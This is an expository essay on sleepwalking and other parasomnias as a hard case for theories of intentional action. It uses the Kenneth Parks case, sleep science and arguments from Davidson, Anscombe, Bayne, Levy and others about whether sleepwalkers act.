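# Sleepwalking and other behaviour during sleep as a test case for intentional action

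## What sleepwalking is and why it is a hard case for theories of action

Sleepwalking is a parasomnia, the medical term for unwanted behaviour or experience while a person is asleep, falling asleep or waking. A sleepwalker gets out of bed without fully waking, does something as simple as opening a door or as complicated as driving a car, and often remembers little of it afterwards. People with other parasomnias talk, eat, scream or hit the person lying next to them. Philosophers of action study the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them, and they disagree about how to classify this behaviour, which has many features of ordinary deliberate conduct but lacks several others. Criminal courts face the same difficulty when a sleeper hurts someone.

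### The Parks case

In May 1987 Kenneth Parks was 23 and lived in Pickering, Ontario. *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism*, by his defence lawyer, Marlys Edwardh (2004), gives the fullest account of what happened one night that month. Late in the evening Parks lay down on the couch to watch television, and fell asleep between 1 and 2 a.m. Later he got up, put on his shoes and jacket and went out, leaving the front door open, which he never did. He drove 23 km, mostly by motorway, to the house of his parents-in-law, Barbara and Denis Woods, and let himself in with his key, carrying a tyre iron from the car. Denis Woods woke to find someone sitting astride him and choking him. He called to his wife and passed out. Parks beat Barbara Woods and stabbed her five times, once through the heart. The couple's children were upstairs and heard a woman scream, then grunting and footsteps coming up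 towards them. The footsteps turned back before reaching their door.

At 4:45 a.m. Parks walked into a police station with both hands cut to the bone and said that he had just killed two people. One officer remembered that he sounded amazed. At the hospital he was still talking to himself: "How could I drive there and not know?" In *Doing without deliberation*, a paper on automatism and blame, Levy and Bayne (2004) write that he "came to" after the attack. If so, he was awake when he drove to the police station, and everything before that drive belongs to a single episode. An episode lasts from a sleeper's first movement until the sleeper fully wakes or goes back to sleep.

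Sources disagree on whether this happened on 23 or 24 May. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992) places the attack in the early hours of 24 May, after Parks lay down on the evening of 23 May. According to the same record, Parks was under strain after losing money on horse races, stealing some $30,000 from his employer and losing his job over the theft. But his parents-in-law knew about his troubles and supported him, he got on particularly well with his mother-in-law, and the family had planned a supper for 24 May to discuss how he might put things right.

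The Crown charged Parks with first-degree murder and attempted murder, and he pleaded automatism, meaning complex behaviour carried out without full consciousness. The jury took nine hours to find him not guilty of murder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Sleepwalker’ Acquitted of Murdering Mother-in-Law After 15-Mile Drive* (1988). A judge then acquitted him of attempted murder because the Crown had to prove he was conscious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleepwalking Man Acquitted Again*. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the judges had only to decide how to classify sleepwalking. Parks was entitled to an acquittal unless it was a "disease of the mind", in which case the proper verdict was insanity. The court upheld the acquittal based on testimony from five defence experts, which the Crown did not contradict, and added that different evidence in another case might lead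 to a different answer.

### Two ways of moving while asleep

Sleep has two main kinds, NREM and REM, which alternate through the night in cycles of about 90 minutes. NREM sleep runs from light to deep, and its deepest stage has large, slow brain waves. REM sleep has rapid eye movements and vivid dreams, and the muscles are nearly paralysed because nuclei in the brainstem block the signals that would otherwise move the body. The French physiologist Michel Jouvet damaged those nuclei in cats, and the animals ran, groomed themselves and chewed while in REM sleep. Deep NREM sleep falls mostly in the first half of the night and REM sleep mostly in the second, as Sodré, Wießner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Awake or Sleeping?*, a review of states that mix sleep with waking.

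Disorders of arousal are incomplete awakenings from NREM sleep, usually from its deepest stage. *Clinical Features and Pathophysiology of Disorders of Arousal in Adults* (Baldini, Loddo and colleagues, 2019) lists three of them. In a confusional arousal, the sleeper is disoriented but does little. A sleep terror begins with a sudden arousal, usually with a scream, and brings intense fear and a racing heart. Sleepwalking covers any more complex behaviour, from walking about to half-purposeful tasks. The same person often has more than one of these disorders, and Baldini and colleagues regard them as points on a single spectrum.

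In REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD), the normal paralysis of REM sleep fails and the sleeper moves, often acting out a dream. In the dream, people or animals often threaten the dreamer or the dreamer's family, and the dreamer hits back. The sleeper's eyes stay closed, and the real bedroom has almost no influence on what the sleeper does. A sleepwalker, by contrast, may look around, turn on the light and go downstairs.

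| | Disorders of arousal | RBD |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep stage | NREM sleep, mostly deep | REM sleep |
| Time of night | Mostly the first third | Mostly the second half |
| Typical age | Usually begins in childhood; can last into adult life or start there | Middle age and later |
| Usual behaviour | Lifting the head, sitting up, speaking; sometimes walking and handling objects | Punching, kicking, jumping, shouting, with eyes closed |
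| Usual recall | Often none in children; fragments in many adults | Often a dream that fits the movements, though over 40% of patients are unaware of their episodes |

Parks fits the left-hand column. He reached the police station less than four hours after falling asleep, and several of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, sleeptalking or similar problems.

About 2–3% of adults sleepwalk, according to Sodré and colleagues, and about 80% of them also did so as children. Sleepwalking is usually described as much more common in childhood, which may be partly because children are more likely to be seen doing it. Baldini and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which concluded that adults sleepwalk about as often as children but have fewer witnesses. RBD is rarer. One meta-analysis estimates that 0.68% of people have RBD without a known cause, and a study of middle-aged and older adults that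 confirmed each diagnosis with a sleep recording found 1.06%. Estimates of "probable" RBD, without that confirmation, run to more than 5%, so the figure depends heavily on how strictly researchers diagnose it. The patients doctors see are mostly men, although the study of the general population found the disorder equally often in women. Over 80% of patients with the typical profile go on to develop Parkinson's disease or a related illness, usually about a decade later.

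Sleepwalking can last from a few seconds to more than half an hour. Unlike the Parks case, most episodes caught on camera involve only minor movements. Baldini and colleagues filmed 45 adult patients over 103 recordings and captured 334 episodes. In 84% of them, the patient only lifted the head, moved a limb or partly raised the trunk. In another 10%, the patient sat up. The patient got out of bed and walked in only 18 episodes, about 5%.

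The same patients' histories are more dramatic than the recordings. Thirty-nine of the 45 had sleepwalked, six had left the house at least once, and 24 described violent or injurious behaviour. Those 24 include people who tripped over the furniture, and the worst injuries were cracked ribs, a dislocated knee and a cut chin. The histories may also overstate how severe such behaviour usually is, because these patients' nights were bad enough to bring them to a sleep laboratory. The recordings probably understate it, since complex episodes seldom happen in a laboratory. Neither source gives a rate for the general population, but both suggest that serious violence is a small part of the subject.

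Behaviours in the middle of the range matter more for philosophy. Baldini and colleagues' patients had got dressed, laid the table, packed luggage, put on make-up, rung a neighbour's bell and, in one case, looked for a fox in the wardrobe, all without properly waking.

### Action, goals and intentions

An action is something a person does, whereas a mere movement is something that happens in or to the person's body. Suppose a woman is holding a full cup of coffee and somebody knocks her elbow. Her arm moves and the coffee spills, but she has not acted. If she tips the cup out herself, she has acted, even though her arm may travel along exactly the same path. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this question as the standard way to introduce the subject.

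Now suppose that someone slides the cup along the table as she reaches for it. Her hand will swerve after the cup before she is aware that it has moved. The swerve by itself is goal-directed behaviour, because it adjusts to reach an outcome. But she did not decide to swerve and had no reason in mind for it. She intended to pick up the cup. Goal-directed behaviour is common in nature. Cats stalk birds and ants build nests, and one can accept that a cat steers towards a bird while doubting that it intends anything. A person's action is intentional only if she does it for a reason or to carry out an intention.

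"Voluntary" is the most ambiguous of these words. If a gunman orders the woman to pour her coffee on the floor and she obeys, she does so intentionally and for an excellent reason, yet few people would say she did it voluntarily. Criminal lawyers use the word to mean, roughly, that the person's conscious mind controlled the body. In this sense the woman does act voluntarily, though she has a good excuse. The Supreme Court of Canada treated automatism as a lack of voluntariness in the legal sense, so the prosecution had not shown even a guilty act, let alone a guilty mind. It quoted the English judge Lord Denning, who had counted spasms and convulsions as involuntary, along with anything done by someone "not conscious of what he is doing", such as a sleepwalker.

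Denning's definition covers both a convulsion, which has no aim or organisation, and Parks's 23 km drive, which had plenty of both. The verdict therefore established only that Parks did not act voluntarily in the legal sense. Philosophers can still disagree about whether he did anything intentionally.

### Davidson's test

The most influential answer to Wittgenstein's puzzle comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In "Agency" (1971), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he proposed that an event is a person's action if there is at least one description under which the person did it intentionally.

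The phrase about descriptions matters most, and an example from a later essay shows why. A man who wants to fly to London, England, boards a plane marked "London", believing that it is going there. In fact it is bound for London, Ontario. He intentionally boarded the plane marked "London", but he did not intentionally board a plane to Ontario, because he had no intention of doing so. There was only one boarding, which was intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second. Because an act needs only one description under which it is intentional to count as something a person did, he did board the plane to Ontario. If someone had carried him aboard unconscious, the boarding would only have happened to him.

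The test gives the results we would want in cases of spilled coffee. If a woman empties her cup of coffee believing it holds tea, spilling the coffee is her action because she meant to empty the cup. If the coffee spills because her elbow is knocked, the spill is not her action because it is not intentional under any description.

The test does not require the agent to have true beliefs or good reasons, or to have deliberated. The killing of Barbara Woods would be Parks's action if he intentionally did something, such as trying to fight off an attacker, and that same event was the killing. He need not have intended to kill her or known who she was.

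But Davidson attached two conditions, and both make the sleepwalker a hard case. The first is that a desire and a belief must cause the movement in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens. The movement matches his desire and belief, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson never managed to spell out what the right way is, and said so. The second condition is that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, though Davidson did not require much knowledge. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally without knowing whether the tenth is coming through, provided he knows he is trying. It is very hard to say whether Parks met even that weak condition on the motorway. His failure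 to remember the drive does not settle it, because the condition is about what he knew at the time.

### What the sleepwalker lacks

In waking life, the features that philosophers associate with action mostly occur together. Someone who drives across a city handles the car skilfully, is aware of doing so, could say why, will remember the trip that evening, and would turn back on realising that it was a terrible idea. A theory of action can treat any one of these features as essential and get nearly every everyday case right. In sleepwalking, the skill survives at least in part, while awareness, memory and judgement are missing or badly reduced, so theories that agree about the waking driver have conflicting implications for someone who drives while asleep.

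The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out a standard conception on which action derives from intentional action, and intentional action is closely tied to acting for reasons. A defender of that conception has to find a reason for which the sleepwalker acted. Harry Frankfurt held that action depends on whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens. A sleepwalker who steers round a table seems to meet that test fairly well, if the sleepwalker is doing the guiding and not just some mechanism in the brain. Elizabeth Anscombe made the agent's practical knowledge of what he is doing central to action, and someone who cannot tell a wardrobe from a fox's den seems to do much worse by that standard. Other philosophers accept simpler kinds of agency, found in animals that may have no beliefs or intentions, and they could attribute one of these to the sleepwalker.

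Levy and Bayne show that sleepwalkers' lack of awareness of what they are doing is not enough to establish that they do not act. An experienced driver on a familiar road also pays little attention to the driving, but people still count it as something the driver does. Levy and Bayne suggest that the difference appears when something goes wrong. A waking driver who meets an unexpected obstacle takes conscious control again at once, whereas a sleepwalker who meets one seems to stay confused and unable to take such control. They also discuss a proposal by the legal philosopher Robert Schopp, who granted that a sleepwalker's own wants and beliefs may cause the behaviour, but held that the sleepwalker is unaware of how the act clashes with their other desires and moral beliefs. Schopp's sleepwalker is a little like the climber, because the right sort of mental states produce the behaviour in the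 wrong sort of way. Philosophers dispute whether such behaviour is a defective action or no action at all.

There are four positions on whether sleepwalkers act. The most restrictive is that they do not, and that their behaviour belongs with convulsions and reflexes however well organised it looks. A middle position is that the behaviour is goal-directed but not intentional. On this view, a cue sets off an action script, a well-learned sequence that then runs without supervision. Others argue that sleepwalkers perform real actions, with intentions and reasons of their own, in a state that impairs their judgement and memory. The last position, which applies only to some sleepers, is that they act on what they dream. On this view, someone who leaps out of bed to escape a ceiling they dream is collapsing is acting sensibly on a false belief, much like the man on the plane to Ontario.

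Some of the disagreement is about what the word "action" should mean, and no experiment will remove it. Much of it, though, depends on facts about sleepers:

- Which parts of the brain are awake during an episode? Some regions can show sleep-like activity while others show waking activity, a condition called local sleep, and it makes a difference whether the regions involved in planning and judgement are among those asleep.
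- Does the sleeper experience anything at the time? Someone who was unconscious and someone who was conscious but has forgotten will give the same report in the morning.
- How flexibly does the sleeper respond? A fixed routine that runs on regardless of the surroundings supports the middle position, and a sleeper who changes course for a reason counts against it.
- Does the behaviour express the sleeper's own attitudes? Parks attacked two people who had stood by him, and on some accounts of agency that mismatch is itself evidence that the attack was not fully his.

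## The view that sleepwalkers do not act

The most restrictive position is that sleepwalkers perform no actions while asleep. Their bodies move, often skilfully, but they are not the ones moving them. This is hard to believe of Parks on the motorway, but defenders can reply that organised movement alone is weak evidence of action. Digestion is a long, well-coordinated process, and the pupils adjust to changes in the light, but neither is something a person does. A movement is an action only if it comes from the person and not just from a process inside the person. There are three arguments based on accounts of what this requires, and sleepwalkers seem to fall short on each of them.

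### The argument from the will

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a movement is involuntary when it is not part of anything the agent believes he is doing. If a man has a seizure while crossing a room and his arm knocks over a vase, the jerk of the arm is not part of crossing the room or of anything else he believes he is doing. Hart said the same of unconscious people, whose movements he described as "not part of any action the agent takes himself to be doing" (quoted in Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci 2017, *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, a paper about the Parks case).

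Michael Moore, another legal philosopher, developed a fuller theory in *Act and Crime* (1993). He answers Wittgenstein's puzzle about the raised arm by saying that what remains is a volition. Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility*, explains that Moore's volitions are intentions with very simple contents, such as that one's arm go up. Someone who wants a drink forms an intention to fill a glass, and volitions then carry out that intention one movement at a time. Moore thought that desires and beliefs could not do this alone, because they always conflict to some degree and something has to settle the conflict. Corrado's *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?* summarises the theory as holding that the act itself is the volition's causing of the movement. The causing must also be direct, which rules out cases like Davidson's climber, whose thought unnerves him and so loosens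 his grip.

Moore added that without consciousness, "sub-personal agencies do not represent our willing or our action". By sub-personal he meant belonging to some part of a person and not to the person as a whole. Combining Hart's and Moore's claims gives this argument:

1. A movement is a person's action only if the person wills it, or makes it as part of something they take themselves to be doing.
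2. Unconscious people will nothing and do not take themselves to be doing anything. Processes inside them may steer the body, but that steering is not theirs.
3. Sleepwalkers are unconscious during their episodes.
4. Therefore, sleepwalkers' movements are not their actions.

Woodward, in *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action*, sets out an argument that would support the second premise, although he is discussing free action and not action in general. Suppose that the self just is the conscious subject, and that unconscious processes belong to it only derivatively. If an action has to come from the agent, then it has to come from a conscious subject, and an unconscious body has no such subject.

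Woodward also describes two cases in which it is easy to confuse freedom with action. In the first, you break the family diet by eating cake while sleepwalking. In the second, you set off for the grocery store at the weekend, your mind wanders, and you take your usual route to work instead. Woodward thinks neither seems to be a product of your free will, because you were not aware of what you were doing. But driving towards the office is plainly something you did, even though you did it by mistake. So the intuition that excuses the cake-eater may only be about freedom or blame, leaving open whether eating the cake was an action.

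Absent-minded driving also raises a problem for Moore's theory of volitions. Critics object that we experience far fewer volitions than the theory requires. A fluent speaker, for example, is not aware of willing each movement of the tongue. Moore replied that we had to attend to such movements when we were learning them, and that it is reasonable to suppose the same mental states still cause the movements after our awareness of those states has faded. The reply is sensible, but it weakens the case that sleepwalkers do not act. If an experienced driver can have volitions without noticing them, a sleepwalker's lack of awareness does not show that he has none, especially when he is doing something as well practised as driving.

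Hart's formula fits habits better. Child (2020), in *Defence of a basic voluntary act requirement in criminal law*, points out that people tie their laces with little or no idea of the precise movements involved. On Hart's account those movements still count, because they are part of tying one's laces, which people do take themselves to be doing. Moore's defenders can likewise say that an unnoticed volition belongs to the person when it carries out some larger intention of which the person is conscious. They can add that sleepwalkers make the small movements without the larger conscious intention. This is probably the best repair available, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the third premise. If Parks took himself to be driving to his in-laws' house, his steering was part of an action by Hart's formula.

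Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci argue that the premise that sleepwalkers are unconscious needs to be shown. They accept that sleepwalkers are less than fully conscious, but point out that their eyes are open and they are sensitive to some of their surroundings. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that sensitivity does not prove experience, since an unconscious patient's pupils may also respond to light. But this reply shows only that sleepwalkers could be unconscious. The label "unconscious" comes from the law, where Lord Denning and others applied it to sleepwalkers, and a legal label is not evidence of what a sleeper experiences.

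In *The actus reus of Dr. Caligari*, an article about sleepwalking and hypnosis, the philosopher Bernard Williams doubts that a theory of action can always give the definite answers that courts want. Philosophers can explain why it is hard to say when a man becomes bald, but they cannot name the moment. Anyone who needs a date needs it for some other purpose and must draw the line themselves. A court must decide whether Parks acted, but our ordinary idea of action may not be precise enough to settle the question. If so, the first premise is stricter than that idea warrants.

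A defender could also make the weaker claim that sleepwalkers may experience something but have lost the sense that they themselves are doing what their bodies do. Garvey, writing about the insanity defence, explores the idea that insanity is fundamentally a lost sense of agency, and suggests that it may belong in the same category as sleepwalking and hypnosis. Some neurological patients seem to lose that sense for one hand while fully awake.

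### Bayne's argument that volition is conscious

*Against Unconscious Volition* (Tim Bayne, 2024) starts from patients with anarchic hand syndrome, in which one hand makes goal-directed movements that the patient does not want to make. The syndrome can follow damage to the frontal lobes or to the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. The hand may grasp a doorknob, seize the steering wheel while the patient is driving, or lift a cup of tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink. Patients try to hold it back with the other hand and complain that it has a mind of its own. Bayne considers volition in general in this chapter and does not apply his argument to sleepwalkers.

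Like Moore, Bayne holds that volitions start and guide behaviour, but he distinguishes them from ordinary intentions. You can intend for weeks to visit the dentist while thinking about other things, whereas a volition exists only while it is affecting what you think or do. In patients with an anarchic hand, some brain state starts the hand moving and guides it towards a goal. If that were all a volition had to do, these patients would have unconscious volitions. Bayne prefers to say that they have no volition to move the hand, because the sight of an object triggers the movement and nothing the patient believes or intends makes any difference. He compares the patient with a dieter who reaches for a doughnut at an office party. The dieter will leave the doughnut alone if told it is poisonous. As far as Bayne knows, the same warning would have no effect on the anarchic hand, and the patient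 would have to restrain it, perhaps by sitting on it.

From this he draws what he calls the master argument:

1. Volition belongs to the person as a whole and not just to some part of the person.
2. A mental representation belongs to the person only if it can contribute to central coordinating agency, which means that it can come into rational contact with the person's judgements, intentions and desires.
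3. Only conscious representations can contribute directly in this way.
4. Therefore, there are no unconscious volitions.

Bayne considers the first premise self-evident and bases the second on a suggestion by the philosopher Ian Phillips. The third is the most open to challenge, and his main support for it is an analogy with perception. Something you perceive unconsciously can speed up or slow down your thinking, but you generally have to be conscious of information before you can reason with it. Bayne thinks the same is true of volition. The analogy is plausible, but a critic could accept the claim about perception and still doubt that it applies to volition.

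To show that sleepwalkers do not act, a defender of the restrictive view has to add that every action requires a volition and that sleepwalkers lack conscious ones. Some everyday behaviour looks like a counterexample. People pace while thinking, doodle, and tap their fingers during a conversation, apparently without being aware of it. Bayne does not deny that these are actions, because someone pacing a room would stop on noticing a venomous snake in the corner. The pacing is therefore connected to what the person knows, unlike the movements of an anarchic hand. He argues that people who pace are aware of it in the background, although their attention is elsewhere. This is difficult to check, since anyone who looks for this background awareness has already begun to attend to the pacing.

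A similar problem arises with experts, because some philosophers and psychologists claim that skilled performers have almost no awareness of what they are doing and that paying attention makes them worse. Bayne replies that experts still know what they are doing without having to check. In his view, a novice has to attend to each movement, but with practice becomes aware of a larger task instead, and the separate movements within it no longer involve their own volitions. Moore, by contrast, held that each small movement has its own volition, which may go unnoticed.

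Woodward borrows a harder case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Drivers mostly signal before turning without being aware of it, yet they do it for a good reason, to warn other drivers. Woodward considers one reply, that the signal counts as an action because the driver formed the habit through conscious practice. But this would not help to exclude Parks, who presumably learned to drive the same way. A better reply is that the driver who signals is conscious of turning, and the signal serves that purpose. This again leaves open whether Parks was conscious of any larger purpose.

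Bayne also has to deal with Benjamin Libet's experiments from the 1980s. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note when they first felt the urge or decision to move. Electrical activity over the scalp began to build about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported awareness only about 200 milliseconds before it. The philosopher David Rosenthal takes the early activity to be a volition that only later becomes conscious. Bayne answers that it may be only an urge. He also cites work by Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggesting that the build-up is an artefact of aligning the recordings to the moment of movement.

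Bayne's treatment of memory causes more difficulty in applying his argument to sleepwalkers. He discusses the philosopher David Armstrong's example of a lorry driver who suddenly "comes to" on a long journey and cannot recall the last stretch of road. Bayne suggests that the driver may have been aware of driving all along but kept little of it in long-term memory. This protects his theory from a counterexample, but the same could be true of Parks, whose failure to remember is one of the main reasons for thinking he was unconscious.

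A defender might therefore do better to drop the third premise and rely on the first two. Parks knew that his parents-in-law had supported him, but this knowledge did not affect the attack, just as a patient's knowledge that the tea is scalding does not affect the anarchic hand. If what Parks knew and valued could not affect the states guiding his body, those states were not his volitions, whether or not he experienced anything.

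This version does not depend on what sleepwalkers experience, but the comparison with the anarchic hand is imperfect. Objects within reach set the hand off, whereas Parks drove to a house he could not see when he set out. The patient with the anarchic hand is also awake, watching and fighting it, and no one is in that position during a sleepwalking episode. In another of Bayne's examples, a distracted father drives to work, forgets that his young son is asleep in the back of the car and leaves him there, and the boy dies of the heat. The father's knowledge that his son was in the car made no difference to what he did, but Bayne still counts parking and walking to the office as things the father did and was aware of doing. The knowledge failed to come to mind, although it could have. A defender of the restrictive view would therefore have to show that Parks's knowledge could not have affected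 what he did, and the attack shows only that it did not.

### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe approached action through the questions people can ask about it. Suppose you see a woman moving a pump handle up and down and ask her why. She tells you that she is pumping water, and she did not find this out by watching her arms. Anscombe held that an action is intentional when a "Why?" that asks for the agent's reason applies to it. "No particular reason" is a perfectly good answer. But someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" is rejecting the question, and so is someone who discovered what they were doing only by observing themselves. Applied to sleepwalkers, the test gives this argument:

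1. People act intentionally only if they know without observation what they are doing, and so can answer "Why?".
2. A movement that is not intentional under any description is not an action.
3. Sleepwalkers do not have this knowledge of what they are doing.
4. Therefore, sleepwalkers do not act.

The second premise comes from Davidson. Without it, the argument shows only that sleepwalking is not intentional, which people who hold the middle position already accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one argument for the first premise. If the woman is moving her hands because she is pumping water, then the fact that she is pumping water is her reason, and a fact can be her reason only if she knows it.

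Parks seems to fail Anscombe's test completely. At the hospital he asked how he could have driven there and not known, which is just the kind of reply that rejects her question "Why?". He did tell the police that he had killed two people. But if he came to after the attack, he may have worked that out from what he saw around him and the state of his hands, which Anscombe would have called knowledge by observation.

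However, as with Davidson's weaker condition, what matters is what Parks knew while he was acting, and he asked his question afterwards. The patient who looked for a fox in the wardrobe may well have known what they were doing at the time. An onlooker would have seen only someone opening a wardrobe, so the detail about the fox must have come from something the patient said during the episode or remembered later. Unless the patient made up the explanation in the morning, they had an answer to "Why are you opening the wardrobe?", and a better one than many people who are awake can give for pacing. There was no fox in the wardrobe, but the patient could still have known that they were looking for one.

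Absent-minded actions are also a problem for this argument. Someone asked why they are pacing may well reply, "Was I?" Taken strictly, the first two premises then imply that the pacing is not an action, which is hard to believe. A defender can reply that people need only be able to engage with the question once someone asks it. People who pace can usually do this at once, without stopping, while sleepwalkers seem unable to do it unless they first wake up. That would be a real difference, but amnesia the next morning does not establish it, because the difference concerns what sleepwalkers can do during an episode.

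Philosophers also disagree about whether intentional action requires knowledge at all. Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies seemed to show that it does not. Anscombe's defenders answer that if the man can check the copies and make more, he may know that he is making ten even while some are still missing. They add that if he has only one attempt, his success would be too accidental to count as intentional. This answer does not cover John Schwenkler's example of a man who is pumping poisoned water into one of several cisterns. The man knows that some of the cisterns are broken, but not which. His happens to be sound, so he is filling it intentionally, although he can only think that he is filling it and does not know.

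Cases like this have led many philosophers to weaken the condition. Some require only that agents believe they are doing what they are doing, or know that they are trying to do it. A sleepwalker with even a dim sense of trying to get somewhere might meet that standard. Others hold only that agents normally know what they are doing. On this view, a sleepwalker could be acting without knowing what he is doing, because a person who is half asleep is not in a normal state.

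## The view that sleepwalking is goal-directed but not intentional

Parks found his car, drove it to the right house and opened the door with the right key. Classing this behaviour with convulsions leaves most of it unexplained. The middle position accepts that sleepwalkers' behaviour is organised around goals and produced by mental states with content, which represent things such as where the door is or how to hold a knife. It denies only that the person governs what happens. On this view, the sleeper has no intention or reason that determines whether the behaviour starts, continues or stops.

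Neil Levy, at first with Tim Bayne, has done the most to develop this position. They were writing about moral responsibility and were willing to call sleepwalking a kind of agency. Their arguments, if they succeed, show that we should not blame sleepwalkers. Concluding that sleepwalkers do nothing intentionally takes a further step, which is the weak point of the middle position.

### Four forms of agency

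Levy and Bayne divide human agency into four forms. In deliberative agency, a person weighs up what to do in the light of her values and beliefs, like an employee who thinks for weeks about whether to defraud the company. In conscious agency, she does not deliberate but still knows what she is doing and why, as when Janice, one of their characters, hears a cry for help in a dark alley and runs towards it. In automatic agency, she is awake but has little or no experience of what she is doing, as when a practised driver follows a familiar road. Automatistic agency is the kind found in automatisms. Levy and Bayne leave open whether these are separate states or points on a scale. They note that one piece of behaviour can mix them, since someone can be conscious of making tea but unaware of how her fingers find the handle of the kettle.

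Levy and Bayne distinguish global automatisms from local ones. A global automatism disrupts consciousness as a whole, as in sleepwalking, some seizures and some drug-induced states. In a local automatism, the person is fully conscious but has no sense of doing one particular thing. Examples include the anarchic hand and automatic writing, in which people write without any experience of directing the hand. Levy and Bayne point out that the writer's intentions still produce the words in some sense, and that nobody has to hold the writing hand down. People can therefore lose the feeling of control while keeping some control. Even if researchers could show that sleepwalkers have no sense of doing what they do, it would not follow that they have no control over it.

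A lack of deliberation does not set sleepwalkers apart either. Levy and Bayne describe a man who sees a stranger drop a fifty-dollar bill and pockets it before he has time to think. Most people would still blame him. They also describe a driver who swerves into an embankment to avoid a child. He deserves praise, although he did not deliberate and would have hit the child if he had.

### Schopp's account

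Robert Schopp had already suggested in 1991 that the important difference is that the wants and beliefs behind a sleeper's behaviour are cut off from the rest of what he wants, believes and cares about. Suppose that Parks, in his sleep, wanted to stop someone from struggling with him and believed that a knife would do it. If he had been awake, that want would have conflicted with his affection for his mother-in-law, his picture of himself as a peaceful man and his belief that killing is wrong. On Schopp's account, the sleeping Parks was unaware of any such conflict. His want and belief therefore did not cause the behaviour "in the manner characteristic of ordinary human activity", and the behaviour is not deeply attributable to him.

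In *Automatism* (1991), Schopp concludes from this that automatism is best understood as a failure-of-proof defence. The defendant argues that the prosecution has not proved a voluntary act, rather than offering an excuse for a proven crime. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned in much the same way about Parks. According to Schopp, American courts had no settled approach, and some described automatism as a failure of proof but still placed the burden of persuasion on the defendant.

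Levy and Bayne find the account promising but object that no single manner is characteristic of ordinary human activity, because people do many things without reflection. The man who pockets the fifty dollars has not consulted his moral beliefs either. Schopp therefore needs to explain why the sleeper's isolation from his own values differs from the ordinary thoughtlessness of someone awake. Levy later proposed a mechanism that might explain the difference.

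### How a script runs without supervision

Levy set out his theory in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), and Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015) goes through the argument chapter by chapter. The argument starts from how people acquire skills. Learner drivers have to concentrate on everything at once, but with experience they hardly have to concentrate at all. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, cite brain-imaging studies in which learning a skill engaged large areas of the cortex and performing it after practice engaged much smaller ones. Levy infers that once people have practised a skill enough, local networks can carry it out without consciousness.

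He calls the practised sequence an action script. It is typically a chain of motor representations in which each movement triggers the next, as when a driver presses the clutch, moves the gear lever and lets the clutch out. A suitable cue starts the chain, which then "runs ballistically to completion", meaning that it can't be steered once it has started. Familiar objects supply many of the cues. Psychologists use the word "affordance" for a use that an object suggests to someone, and for anyone who has handled many doors and knives, the sight of a handle is enough to call up the usual grip.

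Scripts allow some adjustment. A driver's scripts include responses to bends and traffic lights, because the driver practised these while learning. But only the kinds of information that practice built into a script can affect how it unfolds, even if the person would immediately see that other information mattered on becoming aware of it.

In waking life, consciousness makes up for this limitation. Levy relies here on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. King (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, lists systems for planning, decision-making, verbal report, long-term memory and full-blown emotional reactions. Information that does not get this wide broadcast can still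 guide a movement, but it does not reach most of what the person knows and cares about. Applied to sleepwalkers, Levy's argument is roughly this:

1. People can check what they are doing against their values, plans and beliefs only if information about it is broadcast to the systems that hold them.
2. Only conscious information gets that broadcast.
3. In a global automatism, people are not conscious of the facts that make their behaviour right or wrong.
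4. Therefore, their values, plans and beliefs cannot stop or redirect the behaviour on account of those facts.

Levy calls information conscious when people can easily retrieve it for use in reasoning and it is already shaping what they think or do. This differs from phenomenal consciousness, which consists in having experiences. In principle, then, his argument would still apply to a sleepwalker who had vivid experiences, provided that the important facts never reached the sleeper's values. This makes it less vulnerable to objection than the argument that sleepwalkers do not act because they experience nothing. It may also help to explain the amnesia, since an event that is not broadcast would fail to reach long-term memory, among other systems.

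The second premise is only as secure as global workspace theory. Levy overstates the theory's support when he writes that almost all neuroscientists working on consciousness accept it. Shepherd and Levy acknowledge that Levy's thesis depends on this one theory and that there are a number of others. The third premise is a claim about sleepwalkers, and the theory by itself does not support it.

### Parks's drive and the stabbing

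The drive fits this account well. Parks was an experienced driver who knew the way, and scripts could handle steering, braking and following a known route. Nobody knows what cue set him off, although he had good reason to have his parents-in-law on his mind that night. The account holds only if nothing on the road required a response he had not already practised, which is believable for a drive in the small hours.

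The stabbing is much harder to explain, because Parks had not practised stabbing people. Levy concedes that it was more than a reflex, since mental states with content caused it and Parks used the knife the way people use knives. He nevertheless compares it to the movements of an anarchic hand, because he thinks that low-level motor representations drove it, rather than Parks's own beliefs. In his view, Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop, so these facts could not interact with his concerns and commitments.

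Levy suggests that the violence began because something interrupted a script and the sleeper took the interruption as a threat. Levy and Bayne had similarly suggested, based on a medical report of the Parks case, that aggression in automatisms may come from the frustration of a pre-programmed action. These suggestions fit some of the facts poorly. Parks brought a tyre iron in from the car, so he had armed himself before anyone in the house could have got in his way, and Denis Woods was asleep when Parks started to choke him. Something else may have interrupted a script earlier, but there is no evidence of it.

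The suggestion that Parks took an interruption as a threat and fought back also gives some support to the view that he acted intentionally, since he then seems to have had a belief, however confused, and a reason for fighting. Levy has to reply that only some process inside Parks classified the interruption as a threat, and that Parks himself did not believe it was one. Levy can make that reply, but the use of the knife does not settle which view is right.

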